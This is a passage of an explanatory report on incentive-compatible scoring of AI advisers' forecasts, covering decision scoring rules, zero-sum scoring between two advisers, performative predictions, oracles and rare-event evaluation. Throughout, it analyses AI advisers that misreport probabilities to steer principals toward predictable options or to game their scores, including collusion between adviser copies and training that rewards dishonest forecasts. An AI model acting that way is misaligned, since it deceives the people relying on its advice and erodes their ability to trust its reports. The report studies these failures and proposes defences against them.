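Both methods require the company to put a value on every outcome. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the outcome may change what the principal values or how honestly the principal can report those values. For example, an adviser paid according to a client's satisfaction could profit by persuading the client to be satisfied with a bad result. Paying for value also gives the company no probabilities, which it may want for planning its budget or judging the adviser later.

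### Leaving a few decisions to chance

The company can keep an ordinary score if it sometimes takes the option that looks worse. It announces that it will usually follow the forecasts but will leave each option some chance, then divides the adviser's score by the probability of the option it took. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, set out this method in a simple form:

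Adjusted score = (ordinary score for the option taken) / (probability of taking it)

Suppose the company follows the forecasts 95% of the time. After honest reports, it rebuilds with probability 95% and multiplies the score by 1/0.95 = 1.05, or patches with probability 5% and multiplies it by 1/0.05 = 20. The probabilities cancel when the adviser works out its expected score:

0.95 × (rebuild score / 0.95) + 0.05 × (patch score / 0.05) = rebuild score + patch score

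The adviser expects the same total score as if the company tried both options, regardless of which one the adviser's forecasts favour. Honest reports have an expected total log score of −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.26 after rounding. Falsely reporting 20% for rebuilding now lowers that total to −1.48.

Chen and Kash prove a more general theorem that describes every proper score for every decision rule, whether random or fixed. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, later derived this result as a special case of a theorem about truthful reporting.

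Patching 5% of the time lowers the company's chance of success by 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 percentage points, which costs it $20,000 in expected value. The company can reduce this cost by patching less often, but then it tests the forecasts for patching less often too. The last column below shows how many similar decisions it would take for an honest forecast of 25% for patching to beat a false forecast of 10% by two standard errors.

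| Chance of patching | Weight on the patch score | Points of success lost | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 12.5 | about 270 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.25 | about 2,700 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.25 | about 14,000 |

Large weights also create large risks. If the company had only a 5% chance of choosing to patch, but does patch and the patch succeeds, an honest adviser that gave success a 25% chance gets a log score of 20 × ln 0.25 = −27.7. A risk-averse adviser may refuse those terms. Wang and Pfeiffer consider a market in which forecasters buy contracts that pay more when the chosen option was unlikely to be chosen. The buyers can lose only what they paid, but nobody can cap the organiser's possible loss in advance.

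Hudson's more basic objection is that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. The method requires that every option have some chance of being chosen, including one that might bankrupt the company. If the adviser suspects that the managers would ignore the lottery and rebuild anyway, it can again misreport its prediction about the patch without penalty. The method therefore suits small, repeated choices, such as how to release software, much better than a single decision about rebuilding.

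### When the adviser has a stake

An adviser may also care about the decision itself, for example because its developer would earn $50,000 from a rebuild. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes subtracting that benefit from the adviser's pay:

Pay = proper score − the adviser's benefit from the decision taken

The adviser's private benefit offsets the adjustment to its pay, leaving only the proper score. The adviser therefore gains nothing by changing the decision, and it doesn't need to know the company's decision rule in advance. Keeping the rule secret without adjusting the pay would weaken the incentive to lie but not remove it, because the adviser could still guess which forecast would change the decision.

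The deduction may make the adviser prefer to stay silent and hope that the company rebuilds anyway. To rule this out, the company may have to offer as much as the largest financial difference the decision could make to the adviser, here $50,000. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing experts who have little at stake in the decision or whose interests match the decision maker's.

The company also has to know how large the stake is. If it knows this to within a range of $1,000 and applies the deduction consistently, the adviser can gain at most $1,000 by lying, according to Boutilier's result. Suppose the company pays by the Brier score at $100,000 a point. Misreporting a probability by d then costs the adviser $100,000 × d², so it can't profit from moving its forecast by more than ten percentage points.

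Boutilier assumes that the company will observe the forecast event whatever it decides. The company would see whether traffic exceeds the old system's capacity either way, but it would see whether a patch succeeds only if it chose the patch. The deduction can remove the developer's interest in a rebuild, but the developer would still prefer the option with the more predictable result.

### Scoring against a test instead of the outcome

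The company could remove that preference by scoring the adviser on something it can observe whichever option it chooses. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023), the principal holds a private signal about one option. The advisers forecast the signal, and the principal scores them on it before choosing whichever option looks best. The choice can't affect the scores, so the principal doesn't need a lottery.

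For the payment system, the signal could be a trial that independent engineers run on a prototype of one design. The adviser would forecast the result for both designs without knowing which one they had tested. Suppose a design passes two times in three if it would meet the reliability target and one time in three if it wouldn't. A design with chance p of meeting the target then passes with probability

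1/3 + p/3

The rebuild's 50% remains 50%, but the patch's 25% becomes 42%. Converting these figures back triples every error, so a two-point mistake about the trial becomes a six-point mistake about reliability. The adviser also has less incentive to be honest. Reporting 20% instead of 50% for the rebuild would add 0.09 to the expected Brier score if the company scored the real outcome, but only 0.01 if it scored the trial.

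Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method in a simulation with two options and three artificial forecasters, using signals of this strength. After about five million rounds of learning, the principal's choices were as good as those calculated from everyone's information. They haven't tested it with people or with complicated choices. The signal must also be independent of the advisers' information, given the true outcome. If the adviser and the engineers rely on the same faulty manual, the adviser can score well by predicting the engineers' mistake. A principal with no signal of its own could get one from another adviser, but would have to stop the advisers from colluding.

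### Setting two advisers against each other

Hudson's solution keeps a symmetric score and lets the company choose without a lottery, but it needs at least two advisers. With two, each adviser's score is its own ordinary score minus its rival's for the option taken:

A's score = s(A's forecast) − s(B's forecast)

B's score is A's score with the sign reversed. If the company picks a more predictable option, both advisers' ordinary scores improve by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change, so neither adviser gains from steering the company towards that option.

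The company also needs a rule for combining conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the company takes the more favourable forecast for each option and chooses the best option on those figures. Suppose both advisers know the true chances and forecast the patch honestly, but report 20% for rebuilding when the true chance is 50%. The company patches, and both advisers score zero. If adviser B instead reports 50% for rebuilding, the company rebuilds, and B expects to beat A by 0.22 on the log score.

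An adviser who exaggerates can also be beaten by an honest one. If A claims that patching has a 60% chance, the company patches. B can report the true 25% without changing the decision, because the company looks only at the higher figure, and B then expects to win by 0.25. Hudson's proof generalises these two cases. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no adviser could expect a better score by changing only their own report, and every adviser's expected score in equilibrium is zero. If anyone overstates an option enough to make it look better than the best one, or understates the best one, some adviser can expect a score above zero by reporting honestly. In every equilibrium, the company therefore takes the best option and has honest forecasts for it.

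Forecasts for the rejected option can still be wrong, but only by a limited amount. If A gives patching a 1% chance of working, B can exaggerate the chance just enough to make the company patch. B then wins because A's forecast is even further from the truth. The log score strengthens this threat because it penalizes confident mistakes more harshly.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric score with these properties must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident. A company that wants honest forecasts for several options can choose randomly among only those it finds acceptable. This avoids the main problem with a lottery, which is the risk of having to take an option that would ruin the company.

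### A toy test, and two objections

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The simulated principal usually picked actions with high expected value, and the forecasting model's training accounted for how its forecasts changed that choice. Under an ordinary score, the model became more accurate about the actions the principal took but less accurate about actions overall, because it steered the principal towards predictable ones. The principal's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose on both measures and the principal's results kept improving.

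A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer the principal's choice. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the steering faster and further than training in which forecasts had no influence on the choice. Hudson suspects this is because the principal tried a wider range of actions. The results held under a Brier-based score and with more than two forecasts, but they may not carry over to language models advising real companies.

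The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Real advisers know different things, which gives them a new reason to steer the decision towards an option their rival knows less about. Suppose advisers A and B both correctly give rebuilding a 50% chance, but only A knows that patching has a 25% chance, while B thinks it has 5%. If the company rebuilds, A expects a score of zero. If A reports 36% for patching, just above the 35% flip point, the company patches and A expects to beat B by about 0.20 on the log score. Hudson leaves unequal knowledge as an open theoretical problem, but thinks it matters less when both forecasts come from the same model. The experiments with two different forecasts from one model offer some support for this.

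Advisers could also collude. Two advisers whose only goal is a high score gain nothing jointly by colluding, because their combined total can't exceed zero. But suppose both would prefer the company to patch, perhaps because the developer of both advisers sells patches. If both report 20% for rebuilding, the company patches and each adviser still scores zero. Either could gain 0.22 by breaking the agreement, but two copies of one model might both keep to it. Hudson considers groups that coordinate to improve their scores, not groups with other goals. Using advisers from competing developers would be safer, but it makes unequal knowledge more likely.

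The zero-sum scores also need to be the ones advisers care about. If the company pays advisers by these scores but renews contracts according to each adviser's ordinary Brier score, advisers again have an incentive to recommend decisions with easily predicted results.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Choosing an option still leaves many details open. In Hudson's example of a professor deciding where to have lunch, a forecast that he won't enjoy a restaurant could lead him to order something cheap there, making the forecast come true. A pessimistic forecast for the rebuild could likewise lead managers to assign fewer engineers to it. The company can reduce this influence by describing each option in more detail. Hudson shows that this doesn't require comparing every version separately. With 1,024 detailed plans, ten rounds of choosing between halves of the remaining list would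 be enough.

Some forecasts affect events without anyone choosing between listed options. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. If the system publishes a probability q, the true chance of a run becomes

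f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

A forecast is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if it equals the chance that results from publishing it. Here the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Publishing any of them would be honest, but publishing 90% would probably ruin the bank.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
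| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts get equally good Brier scores. A system optimizing for the best possible score would instead announce that a run was certain, even though this announcement would cause a run just under 95% of the time. The log score gives a similar result, with a best forecast of about 97%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For every strictly proper score, there are situations with a single honest forecast in which a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the size of the error follows from setting the slope of the expected score to zero. Unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

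q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − 0.5)

where f′ is the rate at which the true chance changes with the forecast. Suppose the company has already decided to patch, and each five-point fall in the published forecast discourages the engineers enough to lower the true chance by one point. If an honest forecast is 25%, the best-scoring one is about 17%, and publishing it lowers the true chance to 23%. The adviser gains only 0.004 on its expected Brier score, but it has made the project slightly more likely to fail.

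The error is small when the forecast has little influence. In this case it can't exceed half the rate of influence, or ten percentage points. For yes-or-no events that the forecast can influence only to a limited extent, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scores so that the best-scoring forecast is as close to an honest one as the principal wants. They prove this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes. In their simulations with the quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score), errors above 5–10% were common.

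Even a perfectly honest forecast may not be what the principal wants. The 10% and 90% forecasts are both self-fulfilling, so an adviser could honestly give either, but the bank's customers would much prefer the 10%.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different solution in a 2017 paper on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device then determines whether anyone will see it. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no score. If the device hides it, they score it after the event. The oracle can improve its score only by predicting what will happen when nobody reads its answer, so it has no reason to try to influence readers.

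In the bank example, the system would forecast the chance of a run if it published nothing. Readers could then react to the forecast and make it wrong, but the system wouldn't gain from their reaction. Such a forecast suits warnings, where the principal wants to know what will happen without action, but is less suitable when the principal needs to know what will happen after the announcement.

The company could use sealed forecasts for one decision in twenty and flip a coin in those cases between rebuilding and patching, so that the adviser had to prepare honest forecasts for both. The coin would choose the patch in 2.5% of all decisions, which would lower the company's average success rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The company would also learn about the adviser's accuracy from only one decision in twenty. The method fails if the adviser can tell which forecasts will stay sealed, or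 if it would accept a lower score to influence readers.

### When training creates the incentive

Whether an AI system tries to maximise its score depends on how developers train and select it. Calculating a score isn't enough by itself. Training on past events gives the system no direct practice in steering decisions towards easily predicted results, because those events are already settled.

A developer can also retrain a model repeatedly on events that its earlier forecasts influenced. Oesterheld and colleagues find that if each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed and moves the forecasts towards them, the process leads to honest or nearly honest forecasts, though these may still be bad ones. In the bank example, a model that starts above 60% would move towards 90% over successive rounds, and one that starts below 60% would move towards 10%. The model could therefore cause a run even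 though it never learned to cause one for the sake of its score.

Live reinforcement learning is riskier. Suppose a developer lets a model advise real companies and reinforces whichever responses score well. Responses that give the rebuild a 20% chance lead companies to choose the patch and average −0.56 on the log score, while honest responses average −0.69. The algorithm would make the dishonest responses more common even if the model didn't understand why they scored better.

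Hudson lists other ways the behaviour could arise. A model might learn to search possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on past events might learn to optimise its score in general, then detect after release that it can influence the outcomes. Future developers might also use training methods that don't adjust models step by step as current ones do.

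Competition could have the same effect without any further training. Suppose clients hire whichever adviser has the lowest Brier score, and one adviser keeps steering them from options where the predicted event has a 50% chance of happening to options where it has a 25% chance. Its expected score would be 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for an honest rival. After about 48 such decisions, its lead would reach two standard errors, and clients would seem to have good evidence for hiring it. Comparing advisers only on identical questions would prevent this, because a client who had chosen the patch would see that both advisers predicted its results equally well.

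The company can also check whether its own adviser is steering it. It can ask one copy for forecasts before the decision, and tell a second copy, with the same information, that the company has irrevocably chosen to rebuild and will score the forecast. The second copy can't avoid being scored on the rebuild, so it does best by giving its honest estimate of 50%. If the first copy said 20%, the company should find out why before it patches.

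## How can predictions of rare events be scored?

Some recommendations depend on the chance of an event that will probably never happen. Suppose losing its entire transaction history would cost the payment company $400 million, and a safeguard costing $1 million a year would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth buying if the yearly chance of the loss is above 1/400, or 0.25%. One adviser puts the chance at 1% and recommends the safeguard, while another puts it at 0.1% and recommends against it. Their estimates of the expected yearly loss differ by $3.6 million. Yet if one of them is exactly right, that adviser's expected Brier score is better by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

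### How many cases it takes

Each year in which the loss could happen is one case. To compare the advisers, the company can divide the probability the 1% adviser gave to what happened by the probability the 0.1% adviser gave to it. If the loss happens, the ratio is 0.01/0.001, which favours the 1% adviser by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.99/0.999, which favours the 0.1% adviser by only 1.009 to 1. When cases are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Each logarithm is the difference between the advisers' log scores for that case.

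Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give the formula for the average difference. If the true rate is 1%, the 1% adviser gains on average

0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.01407

per case. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20 ≈ 2.996, which takes 2.996/0.01407 ≈ 213 cases. If the true rate is 0.1%, the other adviser gains on average

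0.001 ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.00674

per case, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 445 cases. It takes longer because the evidence has to come from uneventful years, which count for very little individually. For a single company, the two answers are 213 years and 445 years.

Even these figures describe only the average. If the true rate is 1%, the evidence after 213 cases depends heavily on luck.

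| Losses in 213 cases | Chance of this | Odds in favour of the 1% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1 to 7 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 15 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 36% | 150 to 1 or better |

The right adviser therefore reaches 20 to 1 only about a third of the time. Serafini and colleagues found the same difficulty with a stricter standard, which requires the confidence interval for the score difference to exclude zero. They compared earthquake forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 map cells. When 0.1% was the true rate, the interval included zero 70% of the time with the log score and 79% of the time with the Brier score.

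A different scoring formula won't solve this. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that adding up the differences between two forecasts' log scores amounts to a likelihood ratio test. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same rate of false alarms is better at telling two fully specified forecasts apart. A quicker answer requires more information than whether the event happened each time.

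Correlated cases make the problem worse. Suppose the company collects cases from other firms, but they come in groups of 20 that share a cloud provider. If the correlation between losses within a group is ρ, the number of firms needed rises by a factor of roughly 1 + 19ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, about 1,020 firms provide as much evidence as 213 independent ones. If the firms in a group always have losses together, the group counts as one case. *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, a study of COVID-19 models, cautions that epidemics in different US states depended on one another. A model that predicted the autumn 2020 peak could look good in many states through one piece of luck, and the study concludes that reliable comparisons need thousands of data points rather than dozens.

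If the event can happen only once, its occurrence would favour the adviser who said 1% over the one who said 0.1% by 10 to 1, but too late to help with the decision. Until then, each year without the event slightly favours the adviser who said 0.1%. If the loss would bankrupt the company, every surviving company will have a record without such a loss, whatever the true rate.

Predictions are hard to score when events are both rare and hard to foresee, since even the best forecast is then a small number. Some rare events can be predicted reliably. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical finance, notes that only 49 total solar eclipses of a certain type occur in 10,000 years, yet astronomers can predict them with extraordinary accuracy. If one adviser gave an event a 90% chance of happening on a particular day and a rival gave it 0.1%, the first would lead by 900 to 1 after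 one success.

### Log or Brier at the extremes

The log and Brier scores can rank the same advisers differently. On the company's question, the Brier score ranks the 1% adviser first if the loss happens in more than 0.55% of cases, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The log score does so above 0.39%. One loss in 213 cases is a rate of about 0.47%, so only the log score would rank the 1% adviser first. If the true rate is 1%, the Brier score ranks the wrong adviser first 37% of the time after 213 cases, compared with 12% for the log score. If the true rate is 0.1%, the log score ranks the wrong adviser first 19% of the time, compared with 2% for the Brier score. The log score therefore suits a principal who would rather mistakenly trust an alarmist than a complacent adviser.

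The Brier score is also lenient towards an adviser who rules the event out. Serafini and colleagues note that a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true rate. If the true chance is 1%, for example, a forecast of 0% beats one of 2.1%. They suggest that the log score may be the better choice where overconfidence could lead to deaths, because its penalty is unlimited when an event that was ruled out happens.

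Many evaluations limit that penalty to stop one question from dominating the average. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for AI forecasters, treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% in the log score. If the event happens, an adviser who called it impossible loses no more than one who gave it a 0.1% chance. This limit also makes the score improper for very rare events. An adviser who thinks the chance is below about 0.27% can expect a better score by saying zero than by being honest.

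Scoring rare events together with ordinary questions hides skill at predicting the rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 5% chance and 50 about events with a 50% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others has an average score of about 0.125, where lower is better. Another forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10, and so appears better.

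A low score doesn't prove skill either, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) stresses when it compares models with a base-rate forecast. If events each have a 1% chance of happening, an adviser who always predicts 0% averages a score of 0.01. That looks much better than the 0.134 Gemini 3 Pro scored on Bosse and colleagues' questions, but always predicting 1% would score slightly better still, at 0.0099.

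### Why people who always warn look best

People usually judge forecasters after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people, and a court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists were acquitted in 2015. Serafini and colleagues put the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the city at around 0.1% in the days before it struck, so an honest forecast would have sounded reassuring.

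If people grade only the disasters that happened, a forecaster who always gives a 100% chance of disaster gets a perfect score. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They showed the same effect for forecasts of quantities in a simulation with 10,000 cases. Each outcome was a signal plus random noise with twice the signal's variance. One forecaster predicted the signal, another always predicted the overall average, and an "extremist" predicted the signal plus 2.5.

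| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the signal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster did ten times worse overall but best on extreme outcomes. This advantage fades when the signal is strong, because a good forecaster then predicts extreme outcomes without exaggerating.

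The company can avoid the dilemma by selecting cases based on the adviser's forecasts instead of the outcomes. For example, it could take every case where the adviser gave a loss at least a 5% chance and count how many losses followed.

Another option is a weighted score, which keeps every case but gives more weight to accuracy about large outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores that remain proper rank the honest forecaster first again. In their tests, though, these scores were generally no better than the ordinary log score at telling forecasters apart. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that they help when the principal cares about only one range of outcomes, since a forecaster can be good in that range and poor elsewhere. Such a score would suit a company worried only about ruinous losses, but the company would still have few of those losses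 to score forecasts against.

### When a warning prevents the event

A good warning can also worsen the adviser's score if it leads someone to prevent the event. Suppose the adviser says an ageing disk array has a 20% chance of failing this year. The company replaces it, which lowers the chance to 2%, and nothing fails. The adviser's Brier score is 0.04, while a rival who dismissed the danger and said 2% gets a better score of 0.0004.

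Famine forecasts show how hard it is to interpret such a record. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985, estimates how many people will need aid up to eight months ahead. According to Button (2026), in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, the estimates help donors deliver aid before the worst outcomes occur. Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, checked the projections for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020. The projections were right 84% of the time, but accuracy dropped sharply as the severity of hunger rose, and the errors tended to overstate how bad a crisis would be. This pattern appeared to be connected to climate, conflict and differences in humanitarian response. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be famines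 that aid prevented.

*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) found 78% accuracy, compared with about 76% for a rule that simply repeated the previous period's classification. This small difference may understate the value of the forecasts, because if aid stopped some situations from deteriorating, it also made the rule's "no change" predictions correct. Accuracy is also a poor measure because crises are rare. If 5% of districts have a crisis, a forecaster who never predicts one is 95% accurate.

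A forecast conditional on inaction avoids unfairly penalising an adviser whose warning is heeded. For example, the adviser states a 20% chance of failure if the company has not replaced the disks by 1 March, and the forecast is void if the company replaces them. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* makes the same distinction when it defends early models against the charge of exaggeration, because modellers had calculated the very large death tolls for a world without interventions.

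Excluding warnings that people acted on protects the adviser from blame, but nobody observes what would have happened without those warnings. The warnings that remain are the ones people ignored, which may not be typical. Suppose an adviser issues 100 warnings, each giving a 20% chance of equipment failure. Engineers inspect the equipment and find 50 serious cases, with a true chance of 35%, and 50 minor ones, with a true chance of 5%. The adviser is right on average. If the company fixes only the serious cases, about 5% of the remaining warnings come true, and the adviser appears to have overstated the risk fourfold.

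Medical researchers face this problem when they predict a patient's risk without treatment. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) describes checking such predictions against what happened to patients who went untreated. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) notes that this requires data on some untreated people. When a danger is severe and preventable, there may be no such people, and leaving some unprotected to test the forecast would be hard to defend.

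An adviser who raised a false alarm can also claim that prevention worked. Before replacing the disks, the company should ask the adviser how far the replacement will lower the risk and what an inspection of the old disks should reveal. It can then run the removed disks on copied data for a year. If they fail at the predicted rate across many such replacements, the warnings were sound. This test works for disks because the company can remove the hazard without destroying it, which is rarely possible with a famine or an epidemic.

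### Evidence from more common events

Pooling replaces 213 years at one company with one year at 213 similar companies. But getting the average right isn't enough, as with the adviser that always answered 25%. If half the companies have a 1.9% chance of loss and half have a 0.1% chance, an adviser who tells them all 1% will match the total number of losses. With the costs in this example, the lower-risk half would then buy a safeguard they don't need. Pooling therefore works best when the adviser also has to say which companies are at greater risk.

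Near misses provide information that a yes-or-no outcome leaves out. Two systems might both go a year without a 24-hour outage, even if one had 20-hour outages and the other had none longer than 40 minutes. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) compared models trained only on whether wind or rain passed a threshold with models trained on the measured amount. For weather stations in south-eastern France, the relative advantage of training on the measured amount grew as passing the threshold became rarer.

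Scoring forecasts of the amount can also reveal errors that scoring against a single threshold misses. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models for a range of possible values and scored the whole range, which is equivalent to adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold. They used series that grow ever faster and may suddenly turn, such as epidemics and hyperinflation. At long horizons, more capable models did worse because they raised their high-end estimates to follow growth that then stopped. In the strategy game Freeciv, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.42 on this measure but +0.45 on yes-or-no questions. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, its forecast included the possibility that a currency reform would end the inflation, but its central estimate was about seven million times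 too high. More capable models did not do worse on influenza or steady growth, so the weakness is specific to a particular kind of danger.

Analysts can also extrapolate from near misses to disasters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many queries. If a share F of queries fall below some danger level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.9% and 1,000 queries, that is 63%. Estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries reliably predicted the risk in the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, so the two parts may have been more alike than test queries and real ones would be. Extrapolation also assumes that the disaster is a larger version of the near misses, so years of data on short outages are little help in estimating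 the chance that an intruder will delete everything at once.

The company can instead split the loss into more common steps. Suppose the main database has a 10% chance of failing each year, the backup has a 10% chance of failing to restore it, and an off-site copy has a 10% chance of being unusable as well. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of total loss each year. If each chance were really 20%, the total would be 0.8% and the company should buy the safeguard. If the true rate of total loss is 0.1%, the company would need about 606 cases to reach expected odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 0.1% over 0.8%. If the true failure rate at one step is 10%, it would need only about 82 cases to reach the same odds over 20%, and engineers can test a backup every week.

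However, the later probabilities must be conditional on the earlier failures, and a restore test in normal conditions may not show how the backup performs after a fire. A single cause can also produce all the failures at once. If an intruder has a 0.5% yearly chance of destroying all three copies, the total risk is about 0.6%, even if the adviser forecast each separate failure accurately.

### Catastrophic advice that nobody can score

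These substitutes all fail when a catastrophe has no precedent, no comparable cases and no known sequence of steps leading to it. Suppose an adviser tells a government that a research programme would cut the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic this century from 1% to 0.1%. Officials could score forecasts about laboratory accidents or how quickly factories can produce a vaccine, but not the two figures on which the recommendation depends. A century without such a pandemic would be likely under either figure, and if one occurred, there might be nobody left to score the prediction.

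A principal in this position can still check whether the rival forecasts fall on opposite sides of the flip point. In the payment company's case, a safeguard is worth buying on either adviser's forecast if it costs less than $400,000 a year, and on neither if it costs more than $4 million. Between those prices, the company has to choose which adviser to believe, and it won't have a long enough track record to judge who is more accurate.

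## What can stand in for an outcome that is years away?

Some outcomes will be known, but too late to guide the decision. Suppose the payment company cares more about whether its system is still working well at the end of 2029 than about one good quarter in 2027. It has to choose between rebuilding and patching long before 2029, so it must judge the advice by something it can observe sooner. One option is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome, as cancer trials use tumour size in place of survival. Another is a milestone, a dated event before the final outcome that should change the probability of that outcome.

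### What waiting costs

Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that its adviser is right, in which case rebuilding gains $400,000 in expected value. If the adviser is wrong and rebuilding doesn't improve reliability at all, the company loses the extra $600,000 it spent. Rebuilding now is therefore worth

0.8 × $400,000 − 0.2 × $600,000 = $200,000

If the company could find out for certain by waiting three years, it would rebuild only if the adviser was right, and its expected gain would be $320,000. Waiting is therefore worth at most $120,000 more than deciding now, and three more years of outages on the old system could easily cost more than that.

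The adviser may also be gone by then. Developers release new models every few months and withdraw old ones, so a forecast about 2029 will probably resolve after the model that made it is no longer available. The company would then have a track record for a model it can't use, and would have to decide how much to trust the successor.

The old record could mislead in either direction. Metaculus's bots nearly closed a large gap with professional forecasters in about a year, so a record from 2025 would greatly understate what current systems can do. But newer models aren't better at everything, as Merrill and colleagues' results on epidemics and hyperinflation showed.

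The company can connect the two records by asking both models the same new questions while the old one is still available. Suppose the old model's Brier score beat a simple base-rate rule's by 0.03 on three-year questions, and the new model beats the old one by 0.01 on short questions. The best guess is that the new model would beat the rule by 0.04 on three-year questions. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error of the sum is about 0.014. The 0.04 estimate assumes that an advantage on short questions carries over to long ones, which nobody has tested for the new model. A good record across several generations from the same developer would be more reassuring than an equally long record for one model, because one model's successes might depend on something its successor lacks.

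Building a new record takes time even when the questions resolve quickly. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post by a hobbyist who builds forecasting bots, cites a simulation in which a perfect forecaster competed with one whose forecasts were off by 12.5% on average. The perfect forecaster won a 100-question tournament about 92% of the time, but it took about 200 questions to tell the two apart reliably. At three questions a week, the company would need well over a year, and the developer might have replaced the model again by then. Tests on past events are faster but less reliable.

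### When an early measurement can replace a later one

The statistician Ross Prentice set out the standard condition for a surrogate in 1989. Write W for the option taken, S for the early measurements, X for what was known beforehand and Y for the final outcome. Prentice's condition is

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

Once someone knows the early measurements and starting conditions, learning which option was taken shouldn't change their forecast of the outcome. For the payment system, S could be the number of incidents per month in the first six months. If a rebuilt system and a patched one began in the same condition and had the same incident rate, they would need to have the same chance of working well in 2029.

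*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates this condition into two requirements. First, the option must affect the outcome only through what the early measurements capture. Second, no unrecorded factor can influence both the early measurements and the outcome. For example, strong engineering teams may have fewer early incidents and also be better at maintaining a system later. Past data would then exaggerate how much preventing an incident helps, even if rebuilding affected success only by preventing incidents.

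Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements. They use two sets of data. In the first, usually an experiment, researchers know which option each case received and what happened early on, but not the final outcome. The second contains past cases with early measurements and final outcomes, but needn't record which option anyone took. The past cases supply the index:

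Index(s, x) = average final outcome among past cases with early measurements s and starting conditions x

The researchers then calculate the index for every case in the experiment:

Estimated long-term effect = average index with the option − average index without it

(If the option wasn't randomly assigned, they first adjust for differences in starting conditions.) In the simplest case, where each early measurement adds a fixed amount to the prediction, this becomes

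Estimated long-term effect = b₁ × (effect on first measurement) + b₂ × (effect on second measurement) + …

where each b is the measurement's weight in predicting the final outcome in the past data.

Suppose firms similar to the payment company were randomly assigned to rebuild or not, and the rebuilt systems had three fewer incidents per month than the others. Among earlier firms, each additional monthly incident was associated with a four-percentage-point lower chance of success after three years. The index therefore predicts that rebuilding raises the chance of success by (−4) × (−3) = 12 percentage points. If lasting success is worth $10 million, the expected gain is $1.2 million. Rebuilding costs an extra $600,000, so the company should rebuild.

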